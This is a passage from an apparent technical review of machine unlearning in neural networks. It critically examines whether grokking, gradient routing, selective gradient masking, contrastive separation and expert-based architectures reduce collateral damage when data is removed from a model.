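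Useful boundaries between domains may lie inside experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected 6.25 percent of the neurons for each of 18 groups of text. In OLMoE, an open model, the selections for different domains overlapped by 24 percent, or by 48 percent when the comparison included only token types found in all 18 groups. Shared vocabulary therefore accounts for part of the overlap, but many of the selected neurons still differed between domains for the same token types. Some domain-specific neurons belonged to experts that served several domains, so deleting or retraining a whole expert could damage more than the target domain. These percentages measure how many neurons the selections share and do not measure the cosine of their gradients.

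Unlearning can also change which modules the router activates for an input, which the activity-profile model leaves out. *GRIP* (2026) describes how an unlearning method can make the router send questions to experts that hold less of the relevant knowledge, while the knowledge stays in the original experts. The forget score then improves even though little has been erased. GRIP measures how far the choice of experts for retained data survives unlearning, but a stable choice would not by itself show that any knowledge had been erased from the experts.

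*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary training on retained data does not protect all experts equally either. In the example with a profile cosine of 0.25, the first module is active on 90 percent of forget examples and 10 percent of retained ones. With equal weights on the two losses, retained data have the least influence in the module where most of the forgetting happens.

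Reusing modules can also create dependencies that make deletion harder. In *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (2020), the network for each new task combines new modules with frozen ones from earlier tasks, so learning a new task can't overwrite an old one. But changing an earlier task's modules to delete that task will also affect every later task whose network reuses them.

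A separate network for each task would avoid this, but the tasks could then share no knowledge. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that methods with task-specific parts often assume that the task's identity is always available to the network. Ordinary text rarely comes with a task label, and an article on the history of medicine belongs to more than one subject. Developers who want modules to match a future deletion request must also choose the module boundaries during training, before they know exactly what they will have to remove.

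## Whether grokked models forget more selectively

If modules formed on their own during training, nobody would have to choose their boundaries in advance. Liang and Li looked for this in *grokking*, where a model fits its training data but does poorly on new data for a long time, then rather suddenly begins to generalise. Researchers first saw grokking in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

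According to earlier work cited by Liang and Li, two kinds of solution compete during the wait. One memorises the training examples using many of the network's weights, and the other computes the answer by a general rule using fewer. The general solution eventually becomes dominant, and processing that was spread across the network becomes concentrated in smaller subcircuits. Liang and Li reason that an unlearning method could then change the part of the network that handles the forget data without disturbing the rest.

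This account explains why a network might come to use fewer weights, but not why those weights would separate forget data from retain data. In clock arithmetic, one circuit computes every sum, so removing some sums would mean changing the circuit that the others use. Late generalisation and reorganisation also may not always go together. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that in transformers, high accuracy on unseen cases after long training and the formation of a particular reasoning path can occur independently.

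### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Liang and Li trained a ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network (CNN) with 1.2 million parameters on all of CIFAR-10. They saved two versions of each network. The early-stopped version is the best one from before the late jump in test accuracy. The grokked version is from after the jump, typically around step 500,000, which is about 1,280 passes through the training images at their batch size of 128.

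For the forget set, they took 15 or 50 percent of the images in two of the ten classes (1,500 or 5,000 of the 50,000 training images). The rest of the images in those two classes stayed in the retain set with the other eight classes. They then ran the same unlearning methods with matched settings on both versions, using three random seeds. One of the methods, ∇τ, combines gradient ascent with training on retained data. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet at the 15 percent forget rate.

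| Method | Test, early-stopped | Test, grokked | Retain, early-stopped | Retain, grokked | Forget, early-stopped | Forget, grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 73.7 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 100 | 86.3 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.7 | 80.4 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 70.9 |
| ∇τ | 68.9 | 76.0 | 61.9 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 47.1 |
| SCRUB | 73.1 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 89.7 | 85.4 | 79.5 |
| Fisher forgetting | 71.8 | 80.9 | 77.1 | 99.4 | 83.6 | 80.4 |

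After every unlearning method, the grokked ResNet had higher test and retain accuracy and lower forget accuracy than the early-stopped version. Its results also varied less between seeds. Under gradient ascent, the standard deviation of forget accuracy was 15.9 points for the early-stopped version and 1.3 for the grokked one.

However, the grokked version's lead in retain accuracy shrank from 21 points before unlearning to 6 points after gradient ascent, so it lost more points than the other version. The next table shows how many points each ResNet lost from its starting accuracy. A minus sign means that accuracy rose.

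| Forget rate and method | Retain loss, early-stopped | Forget loss, early-stopped | Retain loss, grokked | Forget loss, grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, gradient ascent | 4.0 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| 15%, ∇τ | 17.4 | 29.0 | 15.7 | 52.9 |
| 15%, SCRUB | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| 15%, Fisher forgetting | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 19.6 |
| 50%, gradient ascent | 9.8 | 38.9 | 26.3 | 52.1 |
| 50%, ∇τ | 4.8 | −0.7 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
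| 50%, SCRUB | −1.7 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 20.5 |
| 50%, Fisher forgetting | −1.1 | 16.6 | 9.6 | 31.7 |

With gradient ascent at the 15 percent forget rate, the grokked version lost 0.65 points of retain accuracy for each point of forgetting, compared with 0.38 for the early-stopped version. The grokked version did better with ∇τ and Fisher forgetting at that rate, by a wide margin with Fisher forgetting. At 50 percent, the early-stopped version did better with Fisher forgetting and lost no accuracy on retained images.

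These ratios are somewhat unfair to the grokked version, which usually forgot more. Near a minimum of the retain loss, damage grows faster than forgetting, so a run that forgets three times as much should have a worse ratio even if the network is equally separable. A fair test would stop both versions at the same amount of forgetting. The two versions also differ in how much there was to forget.

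### How much each version had memorised

Before unlearning, the grokked ResNet recognised all of its retained training images but only 80.7 percent of test images. The early-stopped version recognised 79.3 percent of its retained training images and 73.7 percent of test images. A model retrained without the deleted images should recognise them about as well as other new images of the same classes. If the two chosen classes are typical, unlearning should therefore lower the grokked version's forget accuracy by about 19 points, but the early-stopped version has much less memorisation to remove.

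By this standard, Fisher forgetting at the 15 percent rate is the strongest result in the study. It left the grokked ResNet with 80.4 percent accuracy on the forget set, 80.9 percent on the test set and 99.4 percent on the retain set, which is almost exactly what retraining should produce. Liang and Li did not report a retrained model for CIFAR-10, so this comparison depends on how hard the two classes are.

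The result provides little evidence about gradient alignment, though, because Fisher forgetting does not move the weights along the forget gradient, so the cosine between forget and retain gradients does not determine how much damage the method does. That cosine matters most directly for gradient ascent, where the grokked version's advantage depends on which images are used to measure it. The grokked version lost 19 points on retained training images but 0.3 points on test images, whereas the early-stopped version lost about 4 on each.

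Gradient ascent thus left the grokked ResNet recognising retained training images about as well as new ones. It seems to have removed the network's memorisation of the retained images along with that of the forget set, while preserving its performance on unseen data. The unlearning was therefore hardly selective, though this would matter little to someone who wants a working classifier.

The damage also reached beyond the two chosen classes. Accuracy on the 48,500 retained images fell by 19 points, a loss of about 9,200 images, and only 8,500 of the retained images belonged to those classes. Liang and Li included the other eight classes to detect this kind of damage, but they report a single retain accuracy for all ten, so readers cannot tell how unevenly the damage was spread across classes.

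A membership inference attack gave mildly favourable results for the grokked ResNet. After gradient ascent or ∇τ, the attack's accuracy was 1 to 3 points closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing than it was for the early-stopped version. After SCRUB at the 50 percent forget rate, it was 67.7 percent for the grokked version and 84.2 percent for the early-stopped one. SCRUB had not changed the early-stopped version's forget accuracy in that setting, so the attack may have succeeded there because nothing had been unlearned.

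### The smaller network

Unlearning severely damaged both the grokked and the early-stopped CNN. At the 15 percent forget rate, gradient ascent lowered the grokked CNN's accuracy from 100 to 17.5 percent on retained images and from 100 to 5.8 percent on forgotten ones. The early-stopped CNN's accuracy fell from 61.1 to 11.7 percent on retained images and from 74.1 to 11.6 percent on forgotten ones. Guessing would give 10 percent. SCRUB and ∇τ left the grokked CNN with 27 to 29 percent accuracy on retained images, although the forget set was only 3 percent of the training data.

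Liang and Li also report that the grokked CNN forgot faster at the 15 percent rate. With ∇τ, it needed 5 to 8 steps to forget effectively, compared with 15 to 20 for the early-stopped CNN. However, the faster run ended at 28.8 percent retain accuracy, so it saved computation but lost most of the network's ability. At the 50 percent rate, the two CNNs needed a similar number of steps.

### Comparison with retraining on other images

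The comparison is better matched on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Before unlearning, the early-stopped and grokked ResNets both classified every retained image correctly, and their test accuracies were close, at 89.6 and 92.8 percent. At the 15 percent forget rate, gradient ascent left the grokked version with about 48 percent accuracy on both test and retained images, compared with 25 to 29 percent for the early-stopped version. The grokked version also forgot more, with a forget accuracy of 6.4 percent compared with 11.8 percent.

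Neither result resembles retraining. The retrained model recognised 84.0 percent of the forget images, 86.6 percent of the retained images and 84.6 percent of the test images. On the tug-of-war score, where 1 is a perfect match, the grokked version scores about 0.09 and the early-stopped version about 0.05. Liang and Li count the drop to 6.4 percent as better forgetting, but that is 78 points below the retrained model's accuracy and would make the deleted images stand out to an attacker.

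The retrained model is a doubtful reference because it misclassified 13 percent of its training images, while the grokked model had fitted all of its own. A model retrained for as long as the grokked one might have given a different target, although its forget accuracy would presumably still have been far above 6 percent.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, gradient ascent again gave better results with the grokked ResNet at the 15 percent rate. Top-5 test accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five highest-ranked predictions, fell by 30 points for the grokked version and 38 points for the early-stopped one. Their forget accuracy fell to 6.0 and 13.6 percent, again far below the retrained model's 68.4 percent.

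In the random-image test on CIFAR-10 described earlier, the two ResNets also differed little at a 30 percent forget rate. After gradient ascent, forget accuracy was 60.0 percent for the grokked version and 63.0 percent for the early-stopped one, and their test accuracies were within a point of each other. The Fisher forgetting results don't help compare the two versions because both fell below 19 percent on every measure.

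### Gradient cosine and convergence

Liang and Li attribute the grokked models' advantage to lower gradient alignment. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between forget and retain gradients fell from 0.990 before grokking to 0.521 after for the CNN, and from 0.999 to 0.426 for the ResNet. They don't report error bars or gradient norms, or state whether they compared mean gradients or gradients from single examples. Mean gradients seem more likely, since single images of different classes rarely have gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.999.

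The change is very large, but further convergence alone could have produced it. The early-stopped ResNet misclassified about a fifth of its training images, so updates that improved it on the forget set would probably also have improved it on the retain set. By the grokked stage, the network classified every training image correctly, so much of this shared gradient should have disappeared.

In the earlier example, where the forget set makes up a tenth of the data, the gradients are $(1, s)$ and $(-\tfrac{1}{9}, s)$, where $s$ is the remaining common component. Their cosine is 0.999 when $s$ is 25 and 0.426 when $s$ is about 0.69. Removing most of the common component through training therefore reproduces both of the ResNet's measurements without changing which parameters are used for which data.

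The two versions may also have been saved at different learning rates. Liang and Li's training schedule gradually lowers the rate towards zero. If both versions came from the same run, the early-stopped one was saved while the rate was still high, and networks often improve sharply once it becomes low. The schedule could then have caused part of the late rise in test accuracy.

A third saved version, from after the network had fitted all its training images but before test accuracy jumped, would separate the effect of grokking from that of convergence, but the main tables don't include one. Liang and Li ran gradient ascent from many points in one ResNet's training. They report that forget accuracy stayed close to retain accuracy in the early phase and dropped well below it after grokking. This suggests that forgetting became more selective during training, but they measured the gradient cosine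 at only two points, so they cannot show that it changed at the same time.

On SVHN, the early-stopped ResNet already classified all retained images correctly, so a high cosine there would count against the convergence explanation. Liang and Li report 0.999 before grokking and 0.426 after, the same values they give for CIFAR-10. Two networks trained on different images are unlikely to agree to three decimal places on both measurements. The SVHN table may simply repeat the CIFAR-10 results, and their text on SVHN refers readers to the CIFAR-10 table.

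The CNN is another reason for caution, because gradient ascent still destroyed it even though the cosine between its forget and retain gradients nearly halved. Predicting losses from the cosines also requires the gradient lengths and the curvature.

### Feature similarity and local complexity

Liang and Li also used centred kernel alignment to compare final-layer activations for forget and retain images. The alignment was 0.459 before grokking and 0.129 after it, which they interpret as a shift towards separate representations. The measure compares activations in pairs, but forget and retain images have no natural pairing, and Liang and Li do not describe how they matched them.

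If the pairing was arbitrary, the score may mainly reflect the small-sample bias mentioned earlier, which is about $d/(n+d)$ for $n$ images and $d$ independent features of equal size. With 200 images in each set, a drop from 170 independent features to 30 would lower the score from 0.459 to about 0.13, even though the forget and retain sets would be equally unrelated in both cases.

*Local complexity* measures how finely a network divides up the input space around an image. Each unit in networks like these outputs zero below a threshold and a linearly increasing value above it. The thresholds cut the input space into regions, and the network computes a single linear function within each region. To estimate local complexity, one counts the unit thresholds that cut through a small shape around the image, whose corners lie in pairs on opposite sides of it. A low value means the network behaves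 smoothly around that image. The table gives the values for retained images.

| Network | Early-stopped, before unlearning | Grokked, before unlearning | Early-stopped, after unlearning | Grokked, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 28.0 | 7.4 | 35.4 | 15.2 |
| CNN | 34.5 | 9.9 | 53.4 | 18.9 |

Grokking made both networks much smoother, and they remained smoother after unlearning. In the ResNet, unlearning raised local complexity by nearly the same amount in both versions (7.4 and 7.8), so the grokked version was no more stable by this measure.

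Local complexity measures neither the flatness of the loss landscape nor the separation of representations, although Liang and Li treat low values as evidence of both. It describes how the output responds to changes in the image, whereas flatness depends on how the loss responds to changes in the weights. A purely linear model has a local complexity of zero because it has no thresholds, yet its forget and retain gradients can have a cosine of 0.96, as in the two-parameter example. In both networks, local complexity was also similar for forget and retain images, so it does not distinguish the two sets.

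### Controls for flatness

Grokking may lead to a flatter minimum, which could reduce damage without any modularity. Liang and Li tried to test this on SVHN with two further models. They trained one with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and describe the other as a spline model, which divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. The table gives percentage accuracies after unlearning at the 15 percent forget rate. It averages test and retain accuracy because they label the two columns in opposite orders in different tables.

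| Model | Gradient cosine | Gradient ascent, test and retain | Gradient ascent, forget | ∇τ, test and retain | ∇τ, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped | 0.999 | 27.1 | 11.8 | 32.4 | 17.4 |
| SAM | Not reported | 44.0 | 8.7 | 25.9 | 13.6 |
| Spline | 0.815 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Grokked | 0.426 | 48.4 | 6.4 | 56.6 | 12.0 |

Under gradient ascent, the SAM model recovered about four fifths of the grokked model's advantage in average accuracy. Under ∇τ, it did worse than the early-stopped model on retained and test images. Liang and Li conclude that flatness helps but cannot explain all of the benefit of grokking. The ∇τ results support that conclusion if the SAM model was as flat as the grokked one, but Liang and Li did not measure the curvature of either model or report the SAM model's accuracy before unlearning.

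SAM may also change more than flatness. Tang and Khanna found that it reduced feature entanglement between retain and forget sets. If it did so here, some of the SAM model's improvement under gradient ascent could come from less entangled features, and the comparison does not separate the effect of flatness from that of representation.

Before unlearning, the spline model closely matched the grokked one, with 92.7 percent test accuracy and perfect accuracy on its training images. It then did much worse under both unlearning methods, so high accuracy alone cannot explain the grokked model's result. Conclusions about flatness are harder to draw, because an ordinary ResNet also computes a linear function within each region of its input space. Liang and Li do not explain how they built or trained the spline model, or how it differs from the other ResNets.

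The spline model also doesn't fit the gradient explanation well. Its cosine was 0.815, compared with 0.999 for the early-stopped model, so its lower alignment should have made selective unlearning easier. But after gradient ascent, it had lower accuracy than the early-stopped model on retained and test images and higher accuracy on forgotten ones. At least in this comparison, some other difference between the models outweighed gradient alignment.

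### Exceptions and errors in the tables

Liang and Li write that grokked models consistently outperform the others across all metrics. Their tables contain several exceptions, even if one accepts that lower forget accuracy is always better:

- With ∇τ at the 50 percent forget rate on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy was 6.0 percent for the grokked CNN and 3.1 percent for the early-stopped one.
- With Fisher forgetting on a random 15 percent of CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 7.6 percent for the grokked ResNet and 11.9 percent for the early-stopped one.
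- With ∇τ at the 30 percent rate on SVHN, the grokked ResNet scored 16.4 percent on one of the two measures of remaining accuracy, below the early-stopped version's 26.3 percent and the SAM model's 17.8 percent.

The SVHN exception could be in either test accuracy or retain accuracy, because the tables' column headings conflict. Liang and Li's combined score for one row fits only the table that lists test accuracy first. If that table is right, the exception is a loss of retain accuracy.

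The claim that grokked models give more stable results has an exception too. With gradient ascent at the 50 percent rate, the standard deviation of the ResNet's retain accuracy was 0.3 points before grokking and 8.0 after. The means in that setting are also strange, because the early-stopped ResNet kept 69.2 percent accuracy on retained images but only 12.4 percent on test images of the same ten classes.

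Fine-tuning on the retain set should raise retain accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the early-stopped ResNet's retain accuracy fell from 79 to 30 percent while its forget accuracy rose from 86 to 97 percent. Fine-tuning also raised test accuracy from 89.6 to 99.2 percent on SVHN and from 73.1 to 99.2 percent on the ImageNet subset. Gains of that size from data the model had already trained on suggest a mistake in the data or in the labelling of the results. The fine-tuning rows are therefore unusable as evidence for either version, and they weaken confidence in the rest of the tables.

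The combined score cannot resolve these problems. It divides the drop in forget accuracy by the product of the drops in test and retain accuracy, so it becomes very large when either of those two drops is close to zero, and negative when one of those accuracies rises. One grokked SVHN model retained nearly all of its accuracy and still recognised 89 percent of the forget set, yet it scored 5,514. The scores for gradient ascent were all below 0.1.

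Grokking also requires training five to six times as long. In the body of the paper, Liang and Li present it as a way to study useful properties of a model rather than as a recommendation for practice. But the abstract of their version for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, published in August 2026, describes their results as "a practical recipe" for improving existing unlearning methods.

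### "Local grokking" in a language model

Liang and Li could not make a whole language model grok on TOFU's invented biographies, so they looked for individual examples whose learning resembled grokking. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 for 100 passes through the data. They called an example "locally grokked" if its loss fell by less than 0.01 between the 20th pass and the last, and "ungrokked" if its loss fell by more than 0.5.

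They then unlearned sets of 50 to 200 question-answer pairs from one group or the other. The table gives extraction strength for sets of 50. Lower values are better on the forget set, and higher values are better on the retain set.

| Method | Forget set, locally grokked | Forget set, ungrokked | Retain set, locally grokked | Retain set, ungrokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
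| Gradient ascent | 0.344 | 0.518 | 0.605 | 0.556 |
| NPO | 0.360 | 0.554 | 0.619 | 0.591 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.511 | 0.577 | 0.645 | 0.639 |
| RMU | 0.560 | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.630 |

The model forgot the locally grokked examples more thoroughly and kept more of the remaining text. With gradient ascent on sets of 200, it still forgot the locally grokked examples more thoroughly (extraction strength of 0.398 versus 0.512), but the difference on retained text almost disappeared (0.492 versus 0.489). The effect had the same direction for all six methods and all four set sizes, except for one tie on the retain set.

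This is more consistent than the image results, and it avoids comparing two models with different starting accuracies. But two details of the table are puzzling. The locally grokked and ungrokked forget sets contain different questions, yet Liang and Li report exactly the same extraction strength for both before unlearning at every set size. For sets of 150, the results for gradient ascent and preference optimisation are also identical to three decimal places on all four measures, although the methods have different objectives.

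The name is also misleading, because grokking means generalising late and the model learned these examples early. Liang and Li also did not test whether the model could apply anything it learned from an example to new questions.

Liang and Li argued that the early examples were not just easy, because their answers were slightly longer on average, at 157 characters compared with 150. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long answer can consist mostly of stock phrases. They also found no significant difference in final loss between the groups, but two facts can end with the same loss even if one was much harder to learn. The results therefore show that Phi-1.5 can more easily forget what it learned early, which may have little to do with grokking. They did not measure gradient cosines in Phi-1.5, so the experiment cannot test whether lower alignment was the reason.

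## Whether training a model to keep domains apart reduces damage

Grokked and early-stopped models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of separate representations. Researchers can instead train one model to keep domains apart and another without that separation, then unlearn the same data from both with the same method.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to choose in advance which part of a network learns from which data. The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, a mask multiplies the gradient signal at chosen points. A mask value of 1 lets the signal through and 0 blocks it, so different examples can train different parts of the network.

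The simplest demonstration used a network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the image. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16, and penalised large values. A new decoder trained on only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

Their unlearning method for language models has three steps:

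1. Add extra neurons to selected layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget data, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn from them.
3. Delete the new neurons and fine-tune briefly on retained data to repair the model.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labelled, the method raised loss on the forget set more than retraining without the labelled stories did.

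They explain this by *absorption*. Neurons that learn from labelled forget data also become active on similar unlabelled data and reduce the error there, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the internal activations. After training, that dimension also promoted "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

The method made the model worse on retained stories, in proportion to how much data it routed. In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons was not selective either, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The separation appeared only after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary text and briefly retrained it on two of the biology documents, which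 left the loss 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues developed from gradient routing, runs the backward pass unchanged and then sets the unwanted parameter gradients to zero. Masking the gradient at an activation instead would also change the gradients of other parameters, and would still let forget data update the weights that take that activation as input.

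Shilov and colleagues reserved part of every transformer block in the Wikipedia model for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. These dimensions imply that the reserved part holds about 2 percent of the blocks' weights. The table shows how training treated each kind of text.

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Ordinary | Sets all other parameters' gradients to zero | Reserved only |
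| A random 10% of the rest | Sets the reserved parameters to zero | Ordinary | All except the reserved ones |
| The remaining 90% | Ordinary | Ordinary | All |

The first rule confines what the model learns from labelled biology to the reserved parameters. The second trains the rest of the network to work without them. The third applies to text the developer treats as unlabelled, some of which may contain biology, and relies on absorption. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

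Shilov and colleagues measured how well absorption works in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. This percentage was higher in smaller models.

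They also measured gradient lengths in the trained bilingual model with all masks off. The reserved parameters received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. The other parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, though those from English were slightly larger.

During training, masking makes the updates from labelled forget data and from the random 10 percent orthogonal by construction. But an ordinary unlearning method applied after training uses unmasked gradients, which can still overlap in all the parameters outside the reserved part. Gradient lengths alone cannot show whether they overlap. Shilov and colleagues also suggest that direction and alignment probably matter, but they did not measure either.

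### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to vary the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six models on Wikipedia and applied SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps, with ordinary training before that. They didn't delete the reserved parameters or give the unlearning methods their locations.

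Biology moved away from the retained topics as the share of SGTM steps grew, as measured by the variance entanglement score, maximum mean discrepancy and sliced Wasserstein distance. The largest change came between 40 and 60 percent, separating the three models with lower shares from the three with higher shares. Biology also moved away from the adjacent topics (medicine, chemistry and earth science), but only about two-thirds as far. The distance between the retained and adjacent topics, which SGTM treated alike, grew only a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the retained topics. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the adjacent articles contain unlabelled biology, which the reserved parameters absorbed.

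The training schedule probably contributed to the division into two groups. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve, and SGTM always came last. If the rate fell to zero, the last 20 percent of steps account for only about 2 percent of the learning rate summed over the whole run, the last 40 percent for 12 percent, and the last 60 percent for 35 percent. These figures come from the published schedule, not from the paper's analysis. The models with 20 and 40 percent SGTM therefore had little opportunity to reorganise.

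Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from every model with weighted gradient ascent (WGA), weight divergence regularisation (WDR) and representation misdirection (RMU). They tried four to six settings for each method and ran each setting with five random seeds. For each model and method, they plotted the best available trade-offs between forgetting and damage, and compared the models where the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which multiplies the perplexity on biology by about 1.5. The table compares the most separated models with the model trained without SGTM.

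| Method | Rise in loss on retained topics | Rise in loss on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| WDR | About 1.3 times smaller, with overlapping error ranges | Smaller, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear order |

The separated models' benefit on adjacent topics under WGA is especially informative because no unlearning method trained on those topics, so the benefit did not depend on extra training to protect them.

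The fourfold reduction under RMU matters less in practice because RMU raised the retained loss only about a hundredth as much as WDR did. The model with 20 percent SGTM also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, although by the three measures it was in the less separated group.

The experiment repeated unlearning with five seeds but trained only one model for each share of SGTM steps, so the error ranges do not include variation between training runs. Under WGA, the three most separated models also had the least damage. If SGTM had no effect, the probability of this would be 1 in 20.

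### What else SGTM may have changed

This experiment is the strongest evidence so far that a model's internal organisation affects collateral damage. Earlier experiments changed the forget set or the unlearning method, so the difficulty of the data or the details of the method could explain their results. This experiment kept the forget set and the method fixed. However, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than the separation between representations.

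SGTM pushes biology knowledge into a known 2 percent of the block weights, which changes both where that knowledge is stored and how much structure it shares with other topics. It also trains the model to predict some retained text with the parameters reserved for biology set to zero. As a result, predictions on retained data could change little even when those parameters change a lot, whatever the representations look like. This insensitivity would be a form of low curvature, which protects retained data even when the forget and retain gradients are aligned.

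The gradients may also differ in length. Under plain gradient ascent, damage could fall fourfold because the cosine fell from 0.8 to 0.2, or because the cosine stayed at 0.8 and the forget gradient became four times as long, so that a shorter step achieved the same forgetting. The second explanation is plausible because the six models started from different losses, and a model that has learned biology less well would usually have a longer forget gradient.

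Wybitul and colleagues measured the final layer's activations but did not report gradient cosines, so their results cannot distinguish these cases. The differences between methods are also inconclusive. WGA, which reverses the forget gradient, benefited most clearly, and WDR, which has no forgetting loss, benefited least. This is what one would expect if gradient alignment were the reason, but RMU's damage fell as much as WGA's in relative terms, even though RMU does not follow the forget gradient either.

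The experiment also tests a favourable case in which the reserved parameters matched the later forget set exactly, because the same labels defined both. The models are far smaller than current large language models, and biology was the only topic removed.

### Separating representations after training

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to separate the representations of forgotten and retained examples in an already trained model by using a *contrastive loss*. The loss falls when the model gives similar representations to two versions of the same forgotten question, such as the original and a paraphrase, and when those representations move away from those of retained examples.

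Most of their experiments add this loss to an existing unlearning method. When they used SimNPO to make Llama-3.2-3B forget authors from TOFU, adding the loss lowered the variance entanglement score from 17.2 to 5.6. In the main results, it also raised general usefulness from 0.61 to 0.67 and lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.11 to 0.06.

Greater separation did not always protect retained knowledge. On MUSE News, the entanglement score fell from 92 to 11, but the score on retained questions also fell, from 0.48 to 0.42. The model with the lower entanglement score had also forgotten much more, so this comparison does not measure damage at equal forgetting.

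Because the contrastive loss and the forgetting loss act together in these runs, Tang and Khanna added a two-stage test. In the first stage, they trained with the contrastive and retain losses for five passes through the data, without a forgetting loss. In the second, they removed the contrastive loss and ran an unmodified unlearning method for ten passes. The table gives their combined score for forgetting and general usefulness (higher is better).

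| Method | 10 passes | 15 passes | 5 passes of separation, then 10 of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Training the model to separate the domains before unlearning gave a better score than spending the same amount of training entirely on unlearning. But the separation stage itself made the model forget, lowering extraction strength on the forget set from 0.890 to 0.434 while general usefulness fell only from 0.666 to 0.637. Ordinary SimNPO lowered extraction strength to 0.11 in the main experiment, so the separation stage alone produced nearly three-fifths of that drop.

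The first stage omits the loss that Tang and Khanna call the forgetting objective, but its contrastive loss also trains on the forget set and changes how the model processes it. Much of the forgetting had therefore already happened when the second stage began. A fairer control would use another method to lower extraction strength to 0.434 at the same usefulness, then run SimNPO from there. The combined score also does not show how much of the improvement came from less damage to retained data.

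As a side effect, the separation made the model's answers to forgotten questions look less like normal text. A classifier for meaningless text put the average probability that they were normal at 0.59, compared with 0.87 for SimNPO alone. Weakening the contrastive loss to 30% of its usual strength raised this to 0.89 and still improved the combined score, from 0.688 to 0.766.

Over four successive deletion requests on MUSE News, the score on retained questions fell by 37 percent with SimNPO and by 3 percent with the contrastive loss. But the contrastive version also became less effective at forgetting. Its forget score fell from 0.84 to 0.60, while SimNPO's rose from 0.56 to 1.00. This weaker forgetting may explain part of the better retention.

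### Separate experts

Developers can also build the separation into the architecture. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, an earlier design that gives each domain its own expert in every layer. In their version of DEMix, one expert processed stories labelled as forget data and the other processed everything else. After training, they deleted the forget expert.

Deleting the forget expert raised the loss on the forget stories when all of them were labelled. If any share of the labels was missing, deletion lowered that loss, so the model became better at the stories it should have forgotten. The model then relied on the retain expert, which had been trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forget stories.

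Strict separation prevented absorption because only one expert processed each story. The forget expert took no part in predicting unlabelled forget stories, so it could not reduce the error on them. In gradient routing and SGTM, the reserved parameters do take part in predicting unlabelled text. These methods depend less on perfect labels, but their parts are not completely independent.

In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, unlearning can also change which experts the router chooses. *SEUF* (2024) found that text on a narrow topic activated a few experts much more often than the rest, which should make the topic easier to remove. But existing unlearning methods shifted the router away from those experts. The forgetting updates then reached experts with little connection to the topic, and *SEUF* attributes most of the sharp drop in general performance to those updates.

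Such a shift can raise gradient alignment, and a measurement taken before unlearning would not show the increase. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.25, the forget data have the activity profile (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the retained data (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). If the router moves the forget data to the second expert, their profile becomes (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the cosine rises to 0.70. Under that model's assumptions, the cosine between the gradients of large forget and retain sets rises by the same amount.

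*GRIP* addresses the shift by constraining how unlearning can change the router. It measures *routing stability* on retained data as the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning, divided by the number chosen at either time. If a router selects six experts and unlearning replaces one of them, the stability is 5/7, or 0.71.

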